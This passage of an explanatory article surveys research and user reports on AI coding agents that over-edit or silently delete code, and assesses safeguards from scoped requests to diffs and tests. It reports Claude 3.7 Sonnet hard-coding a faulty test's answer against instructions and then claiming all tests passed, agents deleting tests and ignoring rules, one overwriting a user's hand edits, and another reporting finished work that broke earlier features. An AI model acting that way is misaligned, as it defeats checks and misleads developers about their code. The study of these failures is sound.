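Zhu and colleagues count everything a model changed, while Ebrahimi and colleagues check whether particular lines were removed. A repair can add 60 needless lines and still keep the one line that should have been deleted, so both findings can be true. A preference for adding code could explain both. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair fits that explanation, and so does Guard-and-Go, whose passing patches were larger than the developer's in 61% of cases.

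These results would all make sense if models often find the right place to edit but misjudge how far the change should extend. A preference for adding code doesn't explain why GPT-4o dropped three special characters, or why some models deleted code beyond the lines they were told to remove. The idea that models misjudge the extent of an edit is an inference from experiments with different models and tasks, and none of the studies tests it as a general explanation.

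Some of the best evidence that models themselves change more than they were asked to comes from a small training experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues. They added deletion examples to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Afterwards, it left target code behind in 66.5% of CanItDelete tasks, down from 80.4%, but deleted too much in 16.8%, up from 10.6%. The training made the model more likely to delete code without teaching it well enough where to stop. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 97.7% shows that at least one model can respect a boundary when the request marks it exactly, but developers rarely mark one when they ask for a new feature such as a button.

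### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that many Cursor users blamed in early 2025, had a mean excess of 0.119 in Zhu and colleagues' results, below the overall average of 0.195. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Cursor's staff suggested going back to, had a mean excess of 0.278. The comparison is uneven because only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason before answering. Repairing a ten-line function is also a much narrower job than working as an agent in a large project.

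Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 does confirm a different fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to game tests, for instance by writing code that returned the expected answer without calculating it. Anthropic gave the models some tasks that they could not complete honestly, because a test contained an error or the project lacked a component. According to an automated classifier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed 78% of them. It still gamed 80% when told not to game tests and to report any that were faulty. The same instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 51% to 7%.

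In one of these tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a function that calculates integrals, and one test expected the wrong answer. The model wrote a correct function, but when the test failed, it added a special case that returned the wrong answer for that test alone, despite explicit instructions not to do this. In its summary, it wrote that all the tests had passed and described the special case as ensuring "compatibility", without mentioning that the test was faulty.

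The model added code to a function it was writing itself, in response to a failing test, and removed no working feature, so this isn't evidence of silent deletion. The episode does share two things with the complaints: an ignored instruction and a misleading summary, like the commit message that described the loss of sixteen Makefile targets as streamlining. It makes users' accounts of ignored warnings more believable, but it doesn't show how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet deleted anything.

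## Which safeguards work, and what still gets through?

In the forum thread *Cursor keeps changing my code on things that were working*, a user complained that Cursor fixed one thing and undid an earlier fix to another. The company replied that this "isn't really a bug" but typical behaviour for such agents. It advised narrowing the request, writing standing rules, agreeing on a plan before editing, committing working code, reading every diff and writing tests. Narrower requests, rules and plans can make losing code less likely, and commits, diffs and tests help a developer notice the loss or reverse it.

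### Requests, rules and plans

For a narrow request, Cursor suggests the wording "change only function X in file Y, don't touch anything else". There is good evidence for such instructions, since asking models to keep the original code reduced over-editing in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried. A narrow request also gives the developer something definite to check the diff against. Cursor also recommends a separate chat for each task, because earlier fixes can drop out of the context window in a long chat.

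Careful wording can only influence the model, though, so it can't help if the editing tool loses code while merging an edit. That may be what happened in *Cursor keep deleting code*, a complaint about a version from August 2025. The user asked for one new value in a language file, which holds an app's on-screen text, and Cursor removed all the existing entries. The user tries to write "Don't remove or add anything not described" in every request. A second user had the same trouble, mostly with OpenAI's o3 and with long files, and blamed the way that model worked with Cursor's editing tool. Nobody in the thread established the cause.

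A standing rule saves the developer from repeating an instruction. Cursor's agent reads a file called AGENTS.md with each request, and the company suggests including lines such as "do not change unrelated working code". But a rule is only more text in the request, and models don't always follow it. *Commenting Code vs. Deleting Code* describes an agent that kept deleting code despite an "always on" rule to comment it out, which disables the code but leaves it in the file. The rules in *Composer having a run on neglecting rules* banned refactoring without permission, but the agent refactored anyway during another task. Like the other forum posts, these complaints don't show how often rules fail.

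For longer tasks, Cursor recommends Plan mode, in which the agent "locks scope first, then edits". A plan can expose a misunderstanding before any code changes, for instance if the agent proposes to rewrite a whole page to add a button. It helps less with accidental deletions, because a model that leaves out a function by mistake will not have listed the omission in its plan. Cursor gives no figures on how closely the agent follows the plan.

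### Renaming and moving code

Some changes don't require the model to write code. Code editors have long had commands that rename a function or move a file and update every reference to it. *Refactoring made right*, a post about Amazon's code editor Kiro, describes giving an agent access to those commands. In its example, a JavaScript function appears in four files, with eight uses and three imports. An agent that searched for the old name and edited one file at a time updated three of the files and missed the remaining references. The rename command updated everything in one step, because the editor had analysed which names referred to that function.

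With this method the model never regenerates the surrounding code, so it can't leave any out. However, Kiro reports no failure rates, and for languages such as Python and Java the commands depend on extensions that the developer has installed. The commands also can't add new features, such as a button.

### A commit before each task

A commit gives the developer a working version to compare with and return to, and Cursor calls uncommitted work "the most fragile". But a commit doesn't prevent a deletion or draw attention to it.

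The editor's own reject and undo buttons are a poor substitute for Git commits. In *Rejecting suggested changes can delete the entire file*, a user rejected one-line changes and Cursor deleted the whole file, including uncommitted work. Another user reproduced the fault with a file that the agent had created earlier. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a command rather than a faulty edit damaged about 54 files, and "Undo" had no visible effect. Git restored the files, but the user lost all work since the last commit.

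Commits also protect only the files they include. In *Agent erased informed manual remote work*, the user had edited a program by hand on a separate device and told the agent not to undo those edits. The agent overwrote them without fetching the newer copy, and a search of the device did not find the lost version.

### Reading the diff

Cursor tells users to review every diff before accepting it and to reject changes they did not ask for. A careful reader can catch any deletion this way if the diff is accurate, but deletions are easy to miss in large edits. The user in *Cursor keep deleting code* explained that with "so many files" it is easy to miss one and discover the loss only when checking the feature. Small deletions are easy to miss too. A participant in *Quite unhappy with my lasts experiences* wrote that the agent often deletes "one unrelated line totally outside of scope", and had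 wasted time troubleshooting a bug this caused.

Users have also complained that the display leaves changes out. The related threads listed under Vielos's *Cursor modifying files on startup* (2025) include a bug report titled "Only some diffs are shown", which had 238 replies by March 2026. Checking the changes in Git avoids that problem.

As an illustration, suppose that an online shop has a page of orders, and a developer asks for a button that archives an order. The request needs the button, a function that runs when someone clicks it, and a new route, which is an address on the server that the function can call. It doesn't need any deletions. When the agent finishes, Git can count the lines added and removed in each file since the last commit:

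```
$ git diff --numstat HEAD
1     0     orders.html
8     23    orders.js
4     1     server.py
```

The first column shows additions and the second shows removals. A few removals would be normal, since altered lines count too, but 23 is suspicious for a new button. The next step is to compare the names of the functions and routes before and after the edit:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in orders.js | cancelOrder, exportOrders, printLabel | archiveOrder, cancelOrder, printLabel |
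| Routes in server.py | cancel, export, refund | archive, cancel, export, refund |

Comparing function names shows that exportOrders is missing from the new version of orders.js. Counting functions would not reveal this, because both versions have three. The developer can copy exportOrders back from the commit and keep the new button. The same comparison of names would have exposed the sixteen targets missing from HEMgreen's Makefile.

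The single line removed from server.py is easier to overlook:

```diff
 @app.post("/orders/<id>/refund")
 def refund(id):
-    require_manager()
     return refund_order(id)
+
+@app.post("/orders/<id>/archive")
+def archive(id):
+    return archive_order(id)
```

All the old routes are still there, but removing one harmless-looking line now lets employees who aren't managers issue refunds. Neither the line count nor the list of names would catch this. The developer has to read the removed lines, which is quick when there are 24 but much harder in a commit that touches dozens of files.

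### What tests miss

Cursor also suggests writing a test for each fixed bug, so that the test fails if the agent undoes the fix. But a test protects only the behaviour it checks. If none of the shop's tests exports orders, they will all still pass if the agent deletes exportOrders.

Gaps in test coverage are common. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran projects' existing tests on code that agents had added in 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests. The tests executed 61.5% of the new lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. They executed none of the new lines in nearly two-thirds of the Python pull requests. The study did not measure coverage of the lines that agents remove, and older code may have better tests than new code. But coverage figures tend to overstate how well tests protect code, because a test can execute a line without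 checking its result.

A good test does not fully protect a feature. A test that covers exportOrders fails if the agent deletes the function. The agent can then restore the function, but it can also delete the test, which makes the remaining tests pass and removes the evidence of the loss.

Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31 in a small group of Java pull requests. These were pull requests where the agent's changes to the tests had not improved coverage of its new code, though there was room for improvement. Some of the deletions may have been justified, since a test for a feature that the developer wanted to remove should go too.

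A much larger study, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents are not especially prone to this. It covered 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and after adjusting for the size of the change, pull requests involving an agent had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests than those without one. Developers had also worked on the agent pull requests and had accepted all of them, so the sample may exclude the worst cases.

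*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) also included rejected work. It tested seven agents on 199 tasks in an open-source library for numerical computing, and two AI models then inspected the results for signs of cheating. For each agent, the inspectors found weakened or deleted existing tests in at most 1.8% of the runs on which they reached a verdict. Deleting tests therefore looks fairly rare, but if a diff deletes a test, the developer should find out why before trusting a passing result.

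### How often agents break working behaviour

Agents break tests far more often than they delete them. In TensorBench, the share of patches that broke at least one existing test ranged from 16.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 45.2% for Qwen3-Coder. Yan and Kjolstad had told the agents not to run the tests, so these figures show roughly how often patches break tests without that safeguard. In 19 of GPT-5.5's failures, all the tests it had written for the new feature passed but an older test broke.

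*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) follows agents over longer stretches of work and lets them run tests. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives each request in a new conversation and starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. After each request, hidden tests check both the new feature and the earlier ones, but the agent never learns the results.

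On average, the ten agents finished 51% of chains with every test passing. Depending on the agent, between 23% and 43% of attempts broke a passing test at some point. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the new feature worked and only older behaviour broke, so a developer who tested only the new feature would have missed the problem. The agents' own testing was little help. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but in 59% of the requests where hidden tests failed, the agent's own tests had passed.

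One of the failures comes close to silent deletion. GPT-5.6 had added three decorators (labels placed above a function) to a library for building command-line programs. Each one alone turned a function into a command. The model was then asked, in a new conversation, to let developers combine all three on one function. It found the earlier code in the project's history but concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of the decorators so that they no longer created a command when used alone, saw the visible tests pass, and reported the work complete, but two hidden tests failed. Cuadron and Gupta chose this example for its clarity, so it may not be typical.

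The benchmark is harsher than a well-run project in one respect. Its hidden tests for earlier features are never added to the codebase, so the agent can't run them. An agent has a better chance of noticing the damage when the team commits tests with each feature.

None of these figures measures the rate of silent deletion, because a regression is not necessarily a deletion, and tests do not detect the removal of a feature they don't cover. Neither TensorBench nor BOBA-Bench counts unrequested deletions separately. The closest to a direct count is still Chong and colleagues' inspection of single attempts by three models.

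### Showing the agent which tests to run

A large project can have too many tests to run after every edit, and an agent that runs only those near its change may miss a test that the change breaks. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that identifies which tests a change could affect. The tool analyses which functions call each other, which files depend on each other and which tests exercise them, then writes these links to a text file. After making a change, the agent looks up the related tests, runs them and fixes any failures.

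The safeguard was tested on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a small Qwen model running on consumer hardware. For comparison, the model was also given only instructions to write tests before code, without specifying which existing tests to check.

| | No added guidance | Test-first instructions only | Instructions and list of affected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with an empty patch | 14% | 25% | 26% |
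| Existing tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

Broken tests fell from 562 to 155, but two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks. On one task, the unaided agent broke all 322 existing tests, while the agent with the list broke 12. On the other, the unaided agent broke all 80, and the agent with the list submitted no patch. The number of patches that broke at least one test barely changed, from 26 to 25. The list may prevent large breakages, but this experiment is too small to show how reliably.

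Test-first instructions alone made matters worse. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions crowded useful code out of the small model's context window, and that the model attempted more ambitious fixes. The same instructions may work better with larger models. Here too, a few tasks account for most of the failures, with 683 of the 799 coming from four tasks on which the agent broke every test.

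Alonso and colleagues think empty patches increased because the agent refrained from editing when the list showed a high risk. But test-first instructions produced almost as many empty patches without any list, so the instructions may be responsible for the increase. In either case, the tool can't protect a feature that has no test.

### A second agent or an outside check

Developers who don't have time to review every change might ask another agent to do it. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by asking each of ten models to judge 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them correct. The models judged 53% correctly, little better than guessing. The more lenient reviewers accepted at least 77% of the faulty work, and the stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Listing the functions an edit removed is simpler than judging whether code is correct, and agents may be better at it, but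 the experiment did not test that.

External feedback helped more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the work, which raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. But they did not tell the agents what was wrong, and the repairs increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points.

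In tests with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of feedback that didn't name them. A developer who notices that the shop's export function is gone will probably get better results by naming it than by telling the agent that something broke.
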